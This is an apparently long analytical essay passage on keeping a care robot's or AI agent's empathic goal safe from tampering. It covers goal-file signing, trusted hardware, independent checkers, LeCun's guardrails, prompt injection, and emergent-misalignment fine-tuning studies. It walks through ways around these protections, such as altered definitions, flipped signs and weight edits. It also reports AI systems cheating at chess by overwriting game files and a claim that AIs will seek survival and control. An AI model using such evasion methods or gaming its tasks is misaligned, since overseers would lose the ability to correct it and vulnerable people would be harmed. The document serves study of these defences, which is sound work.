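Suppose the care robot keeps its goal in one file and its definitions in another. The goal file contains the goal of offering help to every distressed person and the rule against reducing a person's awareness without consent, and the manufacturer has signed it. The definitions file is unsigned, because each care home adjusts it, for example to specify which staff count as nurses. One line in it is:

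`person(x) if human(x)`

One evening somebody changes the line to:

`person(x) if human(x) and feesPaid(x)`

The next morning goes like this:

1. The robot calculates the hash of the goal file and gets the same number as before.
2. The signature check succeeds, and the robot records "goal verified" in its log.
3. The planner loads the definitions file without checking it.
4. Ann, whose fees are late, starts to cry. The classifier correctly reports that she is distressed.
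5. Under the new definition Ann isn't a person, so neither the goal nor the consent rule covers her.

The log entry is true, because nobody has touched the goal file. The signature guarantees the text of the goal but not its effect.

The manufacturer can protect more of the system by signing a list of hashes covering the goals, definitions, weights, evaluation function, inference rules and classifier. The edited definition would then stop the robot from starting normally. But some parts have to change, such as the list of residents, which the home must be able to update. If the signed definition of a person depends on that list, deleting Ann's name has the same effect as the edit. A designer can instead sign a limit on such changes, for example a rule that software may add a resident but only a nurse may remove one.

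A classifier that keeps learning is harder to protect, because its hash changes with every update. The manufacturer can freeze it, approve each new version, or leave it unsigned. If an unsigned classifier detects consent, the signed consent rule depends on a component that can drift.

### Trusted hardware and remote servers

An intruder might replace the program that checks signatures with one that always reports success. To prevent this, trusted hardware begins the checks in a chip. When the robot is switched on, the chip uses a built-in public key to check the first small program. That program checks the operating system, which checks the robot's software, which checks the goal. Some chips also keep a running record of what the robot has loaded:

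`new record = hash(old record, hash of next program)`

Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final number depends on every program recorded and their order. The chip can sign the number and send it to an inspector, who compares it with the one for the approved software.

This makes it much harder to install a false checker. It gives less protection against changes after start-up, because an intruder who finds a fault in the running software can alter the goal in memory without loading a new program. A signed chain of programs will also run a harmful goal if the manufacturer signed it.

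A remote server can add a check that doesn't depend on the robot's own storage. Vanderelst and Winfield considered a robot that must connect to a secure server to authenticate its ethical rules and stops working if authentication fails. In Winfield's 2018 description, failure disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps running without them.

That difference matters because an attacker who can't change the goal may still be able to cut the network connection. A robot that shuts down might stop halfway through helping Ben out of bed. One that loses only its ethics still has its battery goal and no reason to stay with Ann, so the attacker has redirected it without breaking any code. The robot should probably keep its last verified goal for a limited time, then finish what it is doing, call a nurse and stop. The server is also a single point of failure, since an intruder who controls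 it could approve a harmful goal for every robot that uses it.

### Checkers and approvers

An independent checker examines each action the planner proposes and blocks any that break its rules. The checker should run on a separate computer, and the robot's motors and voice should accept only commands the checker has approved. If someone put a minus sign in the planner's evaluation function, the planner would propose the cruel remark to Ann, but the checker could block it.

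How much the checker helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes something harmful once in 1,000 decisions, and the checker misses one harmful proposal in 20. If their failures are unrelated, one decision in 20,000 leads to harm. But if they share a classifier, and the classifier's mistakes cause the harmful proposals, the checker will miss nearly all of them and the rate will stay close to one in 1,000. A second computer that reads the same altered definition of `person` would not help Ann. Even a good checker only blocks actions, so it can't make a robot with a disabled goal go and comfort her.

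Requiring several people to approve a change protects the goal from one dishonest or careless employee. Suppose there are three keyholders. An intruder has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each of them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when the goal needs an urgent correction. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Intruder gets enough | Urgent correction fails |
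|---|---|---|
| 1, with a single keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two signatures out of three protects better against intruders than relying on one keyholder, and it blocks fewer urgent corrections. Requiring all three gives the best protection against intruders but blocks more than a quarter of urgent corrections. These figures are too optimistic if the keyholders share an office and sign whatever the chief engineer sends them. The robot itself also has to enforce the requirement. xAI had a review process for Grok's instructions in 2025, but the company said an employee's change bypassed it.

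### LeCun's hard-wired guardrails

LeCun made the best-known proposal for hard-wiring empathy into an architecture. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a system of six modules, one of which calculates how much "discomfort" a situation causes it. Part of this module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and can't be trained. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future situations. The system plans its actions to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

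In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes quotes the position paper that followed. LeCun wrote there that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and outside modification to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. To motivate empathy, the cost could be low when the system perceives joy in nearby humans and high when it perceives their pain.

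LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called the fixed terms guardrail objectives. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

`total = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of every state on the way`

Suppose the care robot is taking tea to Ann. Going through the crowded lounge is quick, with a task cost of 1, but brushing past Ben's walking frame adds a guardrail cost of 4, for a total of 5. The corridor is slower, with a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost, so the robot takes the corridor. The guardrails apply at every step, so a near collision on the way adds to the total even if the end result is good. But because the costs are added together, a task with high enough stakes can outweigh a guardrail cost.

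LeCun claimed that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". The experimental results in his lecture are mainly about how well networks learn to represent images and videos, and none of them tests a guardrail. He also listed planning with inaccurate models of the world and learning the cost modules among the unsolved problems.

The design also leaves ways around the hard-wired cost. According to Meta AI, a module called the configurator prepares the other modules, including the cost module, for each task, possibly by adjusting their parameters. In the position paper, the configurator can modulate the intrinsic cost itself. Anyone who controlled the configurator might therefore be able to turn empathy down temporarily without editing the "immutable" part. The intrinsic cost also relies on perception and prediction modules that learn, which leaves the same gap as signing a goal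 but not its definition. If the perception module gradually stops registering quiet grief as pain, the robot ignores Ben even though the hard-wired cost hasn't changed.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that intelligent AI systems would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he didn't think people could stay in charge by dominating AI systems. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He said most such "mothers" wouldn't want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die".

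LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he wanted to hard-wire systems to act only to complete objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds his examples of simpler rules, such as not running people over and not waving an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

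The two proposals are less alike than LeCun suggested. He relies on engineers to make the goal unchangeable, while Hinton relies on the system to want to keep it, which is Omohundro's argument about goal preservation applied to kindness. Hinton also rejected permanent subservience as a strategy, whereas LeCun made submission one of his two main guardrails. Submission can also conflict with empathy. If the manager tells the care robot to ignore Ann until her fees are paid, a designer must already have decided which guardrail takes priority.

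Hinton's version is attractive because the system itself would help to protect the goal. But it would do so only if it could predict how a change would affect it and judged the result by its present values, and it couldn't protect the goal from a change someone else made while it was unable to resist. Neither man presented an experiment or a working system with the instinct he described. The rule about the kitchen knife is much closer than empathy to something engineers can build, because a robot can measure how near people are and how fast its arm is moving.

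### A signed stack of goals

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, combines most of these protections in a design for language-model agents that improve themselves. Each agent has a signed stack of five goals, with the highest priority first:

1. a safety constitution that nothing may change
2. the agent's founding mission
3. the owner's goal
4. an aim for self-improvement, which the agent derives from experience
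5. the current task

Lower goals may narrow higher ones but not override them. The agent can adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the subgoal fits within the existing goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. Changing the mission or whom the agent serves requires the owner's approval.

The parts of the architecture that protect the goal are outside the agent's control, under a separate administrator and, for risky systems, on a separate machine. They include a policy engine that forbids whatever it doesn't explicitly allow, an evaluator with tests hidden from the agent, and a shutdown channel. A new version of the agent has to meet several conditions, and extra performance can't make up for a low safety score. For example, the care robot would keep its old version if an update raised its performance from 0.80 to 0.86,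 more than the required gain of 0.02, but scored 0.97 on safety when the minimum is 0.99.

Yang also calls for a tamper-evident log. A common way to build one is to chain the entries together:

`new code = hash(previous code, new entry)`

If somebody deletes the entry recording that the robot left Ann alone, the later codes no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest code should be stored elsewhere. The log helps people discover tampering and restore the last good version, but only after it has happened.

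The rule about narrowing has a weakness. Suppose the founding mission is to help residents, and the owner's goal is to help residents whose fees are up to date. The second goal narrows the first, so it appears to be allowed. Changing whom the agent serves requires the owner's approval, but here the owner is requesting the change. Whether Ann is protected depends on how the safety constitution is worded and how the system interprets it.

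Yang offers the design as a proposal and reports no implementation. He accepts that no set of tests can prove an unrestricted self-modifying system safe. The separation of powers is sensible and uses familiar techniques, but no one knows how well it would hold against a capable agent.

### A goal that nobody can reinterpret?

Berdinsky and Ushakov make a much stronger claim. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Berdinsky and Ushakov, 2026), they propose storing the goal as a list of numbers built into the architecture, which they call the D-vector, and they say that this makes reinterpretation impossible. A controller for a power grid, for example, would give protecting life an infinite weight, equipment wear 0.5 and uninterrupted service 0.3. Signals circulate in a "reentry" loop between the part of the system that holds the goal and the part that represents its surroundings. The strength of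 the loop is:

`S = log(max(ρ, 1)) × C`

Here ρ measures how much the loop amplifies a signal, and C counts the independent cycles in it. The system predicts how each action would change S before taking it. Berdinsky and Ushakov state that any action that harms a human lowers S and breaks the system's own loop, and that the system therefore never chooses such an action.

The paper includes part of a computer-checked proof that S is positive whenever ρ is above 1 and C is at least 1. The proof is correct, since the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive, but it has nothing to do with harm. The connection between harm and S is supposed to follow from how the designers construct the D-vector, and that construction is the difficult part.

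Their sample code doesn't make the connection either. In one example, a phone's power manager considers two ways of saving energy, one called `safe_dim` and the other cutting off the phone connection. The program contains no D-vector. Instead, the programmers specified by hand how each action would affect the loop:

| Action | Effect written by the programmers | S before | S after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
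| Cut the phone connection | Sets two links to zero | 1.25 | 0 | Blocked |
| `safe_dim` | Lowers one link from 1.0 to 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.22 | Blocked |

The values of S are calculated from the printed formulas. The program blocks any action that lowers S, including the safe one. If the programmers had instead represented cutting the connection as strengthening one of those links from 2 to 3, S would have risen to 1.61 and the program would have classified the action as safe.

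A longer example, the grid controller, does store a D-vector, but the rest of the code never uses it. A separate monitor checks S and raises an alarm if the loop weakens. Typing one character would reverse the sign of the number for protecting life, but S would stay at 1.39 and the monitor would report no problem.

Berdinsky and Ushakov themselves describe how a corrupted update could weaken the loop until the controller treated disconnecting a hospital as routine. They propose that the monitor stop the controller and restore a "golden" copy of the loop's settings. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it relies on an independent checker and a protected backup, so it has the usual weaknesses of both. Even with a fixed number for "protect life", the system still has to learn from its surroundings who counts as alive.

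### Agents that keep their goals in text files

Berdinsky and Ushakov are more convincing about a weakness in existing agents. Many agents that run on a language model keep their goals and instructions in text files. The model receives the contents as text, together with emails, web pages and messages from other agents, so an instruction hidden in a message may compete with the goal. This is called prompt injection. Berdinsky and Ushakov point to agents on Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post messages to one another, but they don't measure how often anyone has redirected one.

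Events in 2025 show that such text can change without proper authority, and that agents will alter files when it helps them. The two unapproved changes to Grok's instructions came from inside the company. Rogelberg mentions a March 2025 study in which AI systems cheated at chess, sometimes by overwriting the game's files. Those files held the state of the game, not the system's goal, but an agent with permission to write to its own goal file would have the same kind of opportunity. Yang cites two research systems from 2025 that edit their own source code, one of which keeps an archive of modified versions and selects among them by their test results. These examples show that the risk is real, but they don't measure how often agents' goal files are altered in ordinary use.

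A read-only, signed file would prevent the agent or an intruder from overwriting the goal, but it wouldn't protect every copy. Agents that work for a long time often summarise earlier text to save space, and a summary might turn "never share a resident's records without consent" into "be careful with records". The model would then work from the summary, even though the signed file was still correct. In Yang's design, separate services hold the authoritative goals and permissions, which the model may interpret but can't rewrite. The software can then give the model the original wording at every step.

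Even then, the model may give a persuasive message more weight than its instructions. A signature can't prevent this, because the instructions are intact and the failure is in how the model uses them. The practical defence is a separate check on the agent's actions, such as a program that blocks it from sending residents' records to strangers, though a hijacked agent might still do harm with the actions it's allowed.

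### A lock also protects mistakes

Protections that keep an intruder from changing the goal can also keep a bad goal in place. Byrnes imagines how this might happen with LeCun's intrinsic cost. People watch video from a robot and rate each moment on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is feeling joy, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and place it in the hard-wired module. The system could then get an almost perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also make films with strange visual textures that happen to score very high. The network would contain these errors from the start, and freezing it would preserve them.

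Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun intended, since the position paper has only a few phrases on empathy. His examples are thought experiments. But the general point doesn't depend on the details, because the architecture would protect a bad goal in the same way as a good one. It would also protect a maternal instinct with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for the "children".

One reply is that people with the right keys can still change a goal that the running system cannot. If two of three keyholders agree, the manufacturer can sign a corrected version, and the robot will install it. When asked how to solve the alignment problem, LeCun himself proposed trial and error in isolated test systems and compared designing objectives to making laws. Legislatures amend laws that turn out badly, so his comparison also suggests goals that are hard but possible to change.

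The reply is sound, but an attacker could use any mechanism that lets designers correct the goal. A designer can reduce this conflict by protecting some parts of the goal more than others. A ban on killing residents should almost never need changing, so it can go in read-only memory. The definition of distress will probably need many corrections, so it should be easier to update. The designer can also let a single nurse stop the robot in an emergency but require several signatures to give it new powers. This asymmetry works for simple powers such as giving medicine. It's less clear that it works for empathy, because leaving Ann alone is sometimes kind and sometimes cruel.

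### No lock protects against the maker

Since the manufacturer holds the private key, these protections cannot stop it from building a robot that exploits residents. Winfield accepted that no technical step would remove this risk. He thought damage to a company's reputation would be a significant deterrent, and that published standards for ethical robot design would help honest manufacturers.

Vanderelst and Winfield therefore turned to law. They argued that robots are tools, so the people who make and use them must remain responsible for what the robots do, and that society needs ethical roboticists at least as much as ethical robots. Existing law already covered some cases, such as weapons and defective products, but they found no binding code of conduct for robotics as a whole and called for work to begin on one.

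In 2018, Winfield thought that even strong governance might leave too great a risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics, which suggests that some of these robots shouldn't exist.

Technical protection can also constrain the manufacturer, if the manufacturer doesn't hold all the keys. A law could require a regulator to sign each version of the goal store, its definitions and its classifier as well, so that the manufacturer couldn't change them alone. Trusted hardware could let an inspector confirm that the robot in Ann's home runs the version the regulator approved. This check wouldn't catch a program that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen's did, because the same software would run in the tests and in the home. Somebody would still have to read the code, but the law would give them the right to do so, and the signature would link the code they read to the robot in the home.

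This arrangement is harder to enforce if the software is open. LeCun wanted groups of users to adapt future AI platforms, which would be open source and have shared guardrails. Anyone with a full copy of a platform could delete the guardrails and run it on their own computer, where no official signature is needed. His answer was that the "Good Guys' AI police" would defeat the bad systems. That would limit the damage at best, and it assumes the police systems' own goals are still intact.

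Winfield's doubt about building ethical robots depends on how the risks compare. Suppose explicit ethics in a fleet of driverless cars would prevent 10 serious injuries a year, while a successful attack through the ethical rules would cause 2,000. Both figures are invented, and there seem to be no good measurements of either. With these figures, the rules would be worth having only if they added less than a 1 in 200 chance of such an attack each year. Only the added risk counts, because attackers can also hack cars without explicit ethics. The answer may differ between machines. A fleet of fast, identical cars on one network is close to the worst case. A care robot that moves slowly, can't give drugs and accepts updates for one home at a time could do much less harm if somebody changed its goal, so the case against giving it explicit ethics is weaker.

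## Would a different representation protect the goal better?

Locks and checkers don't make the goal itself any harder to reverse. Anyone who gets past them can still turn the care robot against Ann by adding a minus sign to its goal. A designer could instead look for a way to store empathy that no small change can reverse.

### Loosemore's web of weak constraints

In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a message to an email discussion list, Loosemore (2011) wrote that human minds may already store motives this way. He compared thinking to a swarm of simple agents, each adjusting its state to fit its neighbours. The links between them are weak constraints, or preferences that other preferences can override.

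Suppose Ann says she is fine. Her words suggest that she is content, but her flat voice, her untouched lunch and the cancelled visit suggest that she is upset. The second interpretation satisfies more of the constraints, so a mind of this kind settles on it, and would probably do so even if it missed one of the clues.

Loosemore thought that motives influence this process from many places at once. A diffuse collection of agents pushes the rest of the system towards wanting certain things, and none of them states the goal by itself. If the system starts out broadly empathic, a cruel plan would violate a large number of constraints. The system would therefore keep returning to an attractor, a state that draws it back from nearby states, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. He claimed three advantages for a machine built like this:

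1. It could develop only those new ideas about how to behave that fitted its wish to help people.
2. If it could redesign itself, it would keep its motives consistent with the original ones, so they would not drift.
3. A random fault would be very unlikely to give it violent motives.

His example of a random fault was a cosmic ray striking the hardware that holds the machine's motives. He thought this was about as likely to create a new, violent motive as a cosmic ray striking a person was to give them a working third arm. Damage to something complicated usually breaks it and rarely turns it into something else that works.

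In 2014, Loosemore named the design Swarm Relaxation Intelligence and contrasted it with the "single-point-of-failure encoding" of goals in logical AI. The design might still calculate how desirable an outcome is, but no such number would play a pivotal role. He offered no working AI system. In 2011 he said he was trying to build one, and in 2014 the only examples he gave were the world's seven billion people.

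Humans are awkward evidence that a design is safe, because they aren't safe themselves. Loosemore agreed, but he attributed the danger to separate modules for selfishness and aggression, which he said a designer could leave out to get "an altruistic saint". He gave no evidence that these modules could be removed without affecting other motives. If motives are stable because they support one another, removing some may weaken the rest.

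The effects of brain damage give the third claim some support. Certain kinds of dementia can make a kind person indifferent to others, but they don't usually produce a careful, competent plan to hurt people. Indifference would still be bad for Ann, though it is closer to a disabled goal than to a redirected one.

### Recovery in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is simple enough to test the idea of settling back with arithmetic. Each element is either +1 or −1, and the network can store a pattern of these values. Loosemore's agents would be far more complicated, so the network tests only whether many weak links can repair damage.

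The network stores a pattern in the connections between its elements:

`w(i, j) = p(i) × p(j)`

Here p(i) is the stored value of element i, and w(i, j) is the connection between elements i and j. The connection is +1 if their stored values match and −1 if they differ. To update an element, the network adds up the signals from all the others:

`input(i) = sum over every other j of: w(i, j) × s(j)`

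The current value of element j is s(j). If the input is positive, element i becomes +1, and if it's negative, element i becomes −1.

Suppose a network of three elements stores +1, −1, +1. The first element connects to the second with weight −1 and to the third with weight +1. If a fault changes the first element to −1, its input is (−1) × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 2, which is positive, so the element returns to +1.

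Now suppose 100 elements store the care robot's values. One element might be +1 if the robot approaches people who cry and −1 if it avoids them, although a single element in a real network would rarely have such a clear meaning. The overlap measures how much of the pattern is intact:

`overlap = (unaltered elements − altered elements) / 100`

If somebody alters 30 of the 100 elements, the overlap is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.4. Each unaltered element receives signals from 69 other unaltered elements, which push it towards its stored value, and from 30 altered ones, which push it away. The net signal towards the stored value is 69 − 30 = 39. For each altered element, it is 70 − 29 = 41. Every element therefore takes its stored value, which restores the whole pattern.

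If somebody alters 60 elements, the overlap is −0.2 and the net signals become negative. The unaltered elements then change too, and the network settles on the exact opposite of the stored pattern.

| Elements altered | Overlap | Net signal towards the stored value (unaltered / altered elements) | Result | Result with a bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 | +39 / +41 | Stored pattern | Stored pattern |
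| 60 | −0.2 | −21 / −19 | Exact opposite | Stored pattern |
| 70 | −0.4 | −41 / −39 | Exact opposite | Exact opposite |

The opposite pattern is stable because the connections record only which pairs of elements match. If two elements match, they still match after both change sign. A network that stores a kind pattern therefore also stores its cruel opposite, and the two are equally stable.

A designer can remove this symmetry by adding a bias, a constant push on each element towards its stored value:

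`input(i) = signals from the other elements + b × p(i)`

With b at 30, the network recovers from 60 alterations because the net signals rise from −21 and −19 to +9 and +11. After 70 alterations they are still negative, so the network does not recover. The cruel pattern now attracts fewer starting states, but it remains stable because each of its elements receives 99 signals against its stored value and only 30 in favour.

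The bias must exceed 99 to eliminate the cruel pattern. If the designer sets b to 120, the network will recover from any number of alterations, but b becomes a single point of failure. Changing it to −120 would give each element of an intact pattern an input of 99 − 120 = −21 towards its stored value, and the whole network would turn to the opposite. With the weaker bias of 30, the same change of sign would leave an intact pattern in place, though the network could then recover from only 34 alterations.

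### Random damage and deliberate change

For random damage, the example supports Loosemore. If each element has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, about 10 of the 100 will fail, and the chance that 50 or more fail is less than one in a billion trillion. Losing connections also does little harm. If half of them failed at random while 30 elements were altered, a typical element would still receive about 35 signals in favour of its stored value and 15 against. The protection is much weaker if the failures have a common cause, such as a programming error in the update rule.

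An engineer can give a stated goal similar protection more easily by keeping three copies and having the robot use whichever version at least two of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about three in a million. The copies protect the goal from corruption, such as by a cosmic ray, but they don't help if the goal was badly written.

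The network's ability to recover can help someone who changes the goal deliberately. Suppose an attacker wants to reverse the values of 20 of the 100 elements. Changing those elements directly fails, because the other 80 restore them. But the attacker can recalculate the connections from the new pattern, which reverses 1,600 of the 4,950. The network then reverses the 20 elements. If an engineer notices and resets all 100 elements to their old values, the network reverses the same 20 again.

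The attacker has to alter 1,600 numbers, but a program can do that in a moment. Comparing the connections with a saved copy would reveal the change, as it would for a stated goal, but the change is harder to understand. An inspector who finds a deleted `not` can tell roughly what the robot will now do, but one who finds a reversed connection learns only that two elements used to match and now differ.

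Learning also weakens Loosemore's second claim. A network that resists one large change may still be changed by a series of small ones. If the connections adapt to five altered elements before the network has restored them, the network will then maintain the new pattern. Twenty such steps could reverse all 100 values, even though no single step violated many constraints.

### A lesson in bad code

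Large language models offer evidence on a much larger scale. Their values are distributed over billions of weights, and although they aren't swarm relaxation systems, Loosemore thought his design had more in common with neural networks than with logical AI. An attacker can't change such a model's values by editing a line about kindness. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples.

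In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without disclosing them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the team had picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

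Two controls suggested that something about the insecure code, rather than training on code in general, caused the misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a security course. This second result suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

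The effect also occurs outside programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same subjects produced no such change.

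Later replications disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They subtracted the effect of fine-tuning on secure code and ran each test twice. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

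*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Matched training on good answers had almost no effect.

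Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their ranking may partly reflect chance. The model that scored 0.001 may also have scored so low because the training method changed fewer of its parts.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment, but found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. The effect may come partly from surface features of the training data and choices in the evaluation. Together, the replications show that narrow training can make harmful behaviour spread in some models, but they don't yet give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

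### Why the lesson spreads

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Bad code is easier to predict as the work of a careless or malicious person, so fine-tuning on it may strengthen the model's tendency to write as such a person, who would also give bad advice about money or medicine.

Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into features, each of which corresponds to a direction in that activity. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

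Nadaf tested the idea in a smaller model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left the figure at 27.5 per cent. Adding the identified directions to the model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

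That is good evidence that something already in the model helps produce the change, though it comes from only one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf may have prevented it from representing bad characters at all.

Two other papers suggest the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every misaligned model it examined.

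The role of intention is less certain than the original control suggested. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on the "educational" code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for ordinary insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after the educational training if a question included a statement that it was for educational purposes (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley also worked on the original paper, so this finding is partly a self-correction.

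### Do connected values resist harm or spread it?

Loosemore expected the links between values to restore any value that was disturbed. In emergent misalignment, disturbing one behaviour seems to shift the others in the same direction. The Hopfield network can do both, because if 30 of its 100 elements are altered, the other 70 restore them, but if 60 are altered, the other 40 change too.

Fine-tuning is more like the attack on the connections than the cosmic ray, because it changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour. The model may not return to its old values afterwards. If a care robot's empathy shared its structure with honesty, patience and respect for privacy, training the robot to be slightly dishonest about fees might also make it less kind to Ann. In a goal store, changing a separate rule about fees would not affect the rule about distress unless some other part of the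 system connected them.

The spread can be avoided. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that most had learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the wider harm while keeping 93 per cent of the new skill on average. This helps a company that trains on bad data by accident, but an attacker can keep training past that point.

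Links between behaviours can also make repair easier. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to the original fault. This looks a little like the return to an attractor that Loosemore described, though the model needed new training to return.

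But the repair may only hide the damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they still gave malicious answers when asked to format their replies like the code they were first trained on.

Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the ordinary test and 22.3 per cent of the time with the code-like format. In another experiment, the only harmful examples were poisonous fish recipes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A care robot could likewise behave well in every conversation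 its testers thought of and still be cruel in one that resembled the bad training data.

Nadaf also tried to remove the harmful directions from the weights after fine-tuning, but the edit failed. A push of the same strength as before brought the misalignment back, and about 97 per cent of the structure that carried it was still in the space the edit was supposed to clear. A distributed harmful tendency may therefore be as hard to remove as a distributed good one.

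A distributed design is considerably harder to read than a list of explicit goals. A trained network isn't completely opaque, since Wang and colleagues could detect their toxic feature when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before ordinary tests showed any misalignment. But they needed a specialised tool and examples of the misbehaviour to find the features that mattered, and one feature doesn't provide a complete list of the model's values. Since a distributed design's protection against deliberate change is doubtful, the main reason to choose one is that it can use context and respond sensibly to situations nobody wrote a rule for.

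### Empathy as a social drive

A designer could also build in a drive from which the system learns to care, rather than writing the goal explicitly. People seem to acquire some of their kindness this way. Most children dislike seeing a friend cry and enjoy cheering the friend up, even though nobody has given them a definition of distress. Over the years, these feelings help shape their habits and principles.

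In a machine, the drive would be a rule that produces rewards for learning. A simple version is:

`reward = k × improvement in how the other person feels`

When k is positive, the robot learns to do things that make Ann feel better. By itself, this drive could lead the robot to drug her, because a drug might make her feel better than any conversation could. A second drive could reward the robot when people think well of it. In humans, a wish for approval can grow into pride in being honest or considerate, even when nobody is watching. A robot that took pride in respecting residents' wishes would have a reason not to drug them.

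The drive for approval is also dangerous, because a robot that sees how people react to it may learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. A weak robot might become a flatterer, and a very powerful one might change people's minds to make them admire it. The designer would have to balance the two drives, and human experience is an uncertain guide to how they would work in a machine much more powerful than the people around it.

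The reward rule also depends on locating "how the other person feels" in a world model that the robot learned without labels. Human social instincts seem to rely partly on simple cues such as faces, voices and movement. A robot that used the same cues might overlook a resident whose face hardly moves, or try to comfort a doll.

The minus sign is a problem for the drive too. In people, one mechanism may produce both sympathy for friends and pleasure in the suffering of enemies, depending on how they regard the other person. A machine that copied this mechanism would have a setting like k, positive for friends and negative for enemies. The designer could fix the setting as positive to leave out spite, but anyone who reversed it would be training the robot to enjoy Ann's distress.

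Like the flipped sign at OpenAI, the reversal would take effect only through further training, and correcting k would not undo the effects of that training. But the robot would keep its kind habits until new experience changed them, which might give the staff time to notice.

An engineer could read the reward rule, but not the motives that developed from it. The same drive might make a robot patient, flattering or obsessed with one cheerful resident, and its makers would have to watch it to find out which. If the drive worked, it could be more useful than a list of rules, because it might give the robot a reason to look for what a particular resident needs. The idea is still a sketch, with no tested method for producing the right motives.

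### Leaving out the full statement of values

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument about reversed signs leads to a different remedy, which is to store less. He thought designers should keep a system much more than one sign change away from any design that would seek an outcome worse than death.

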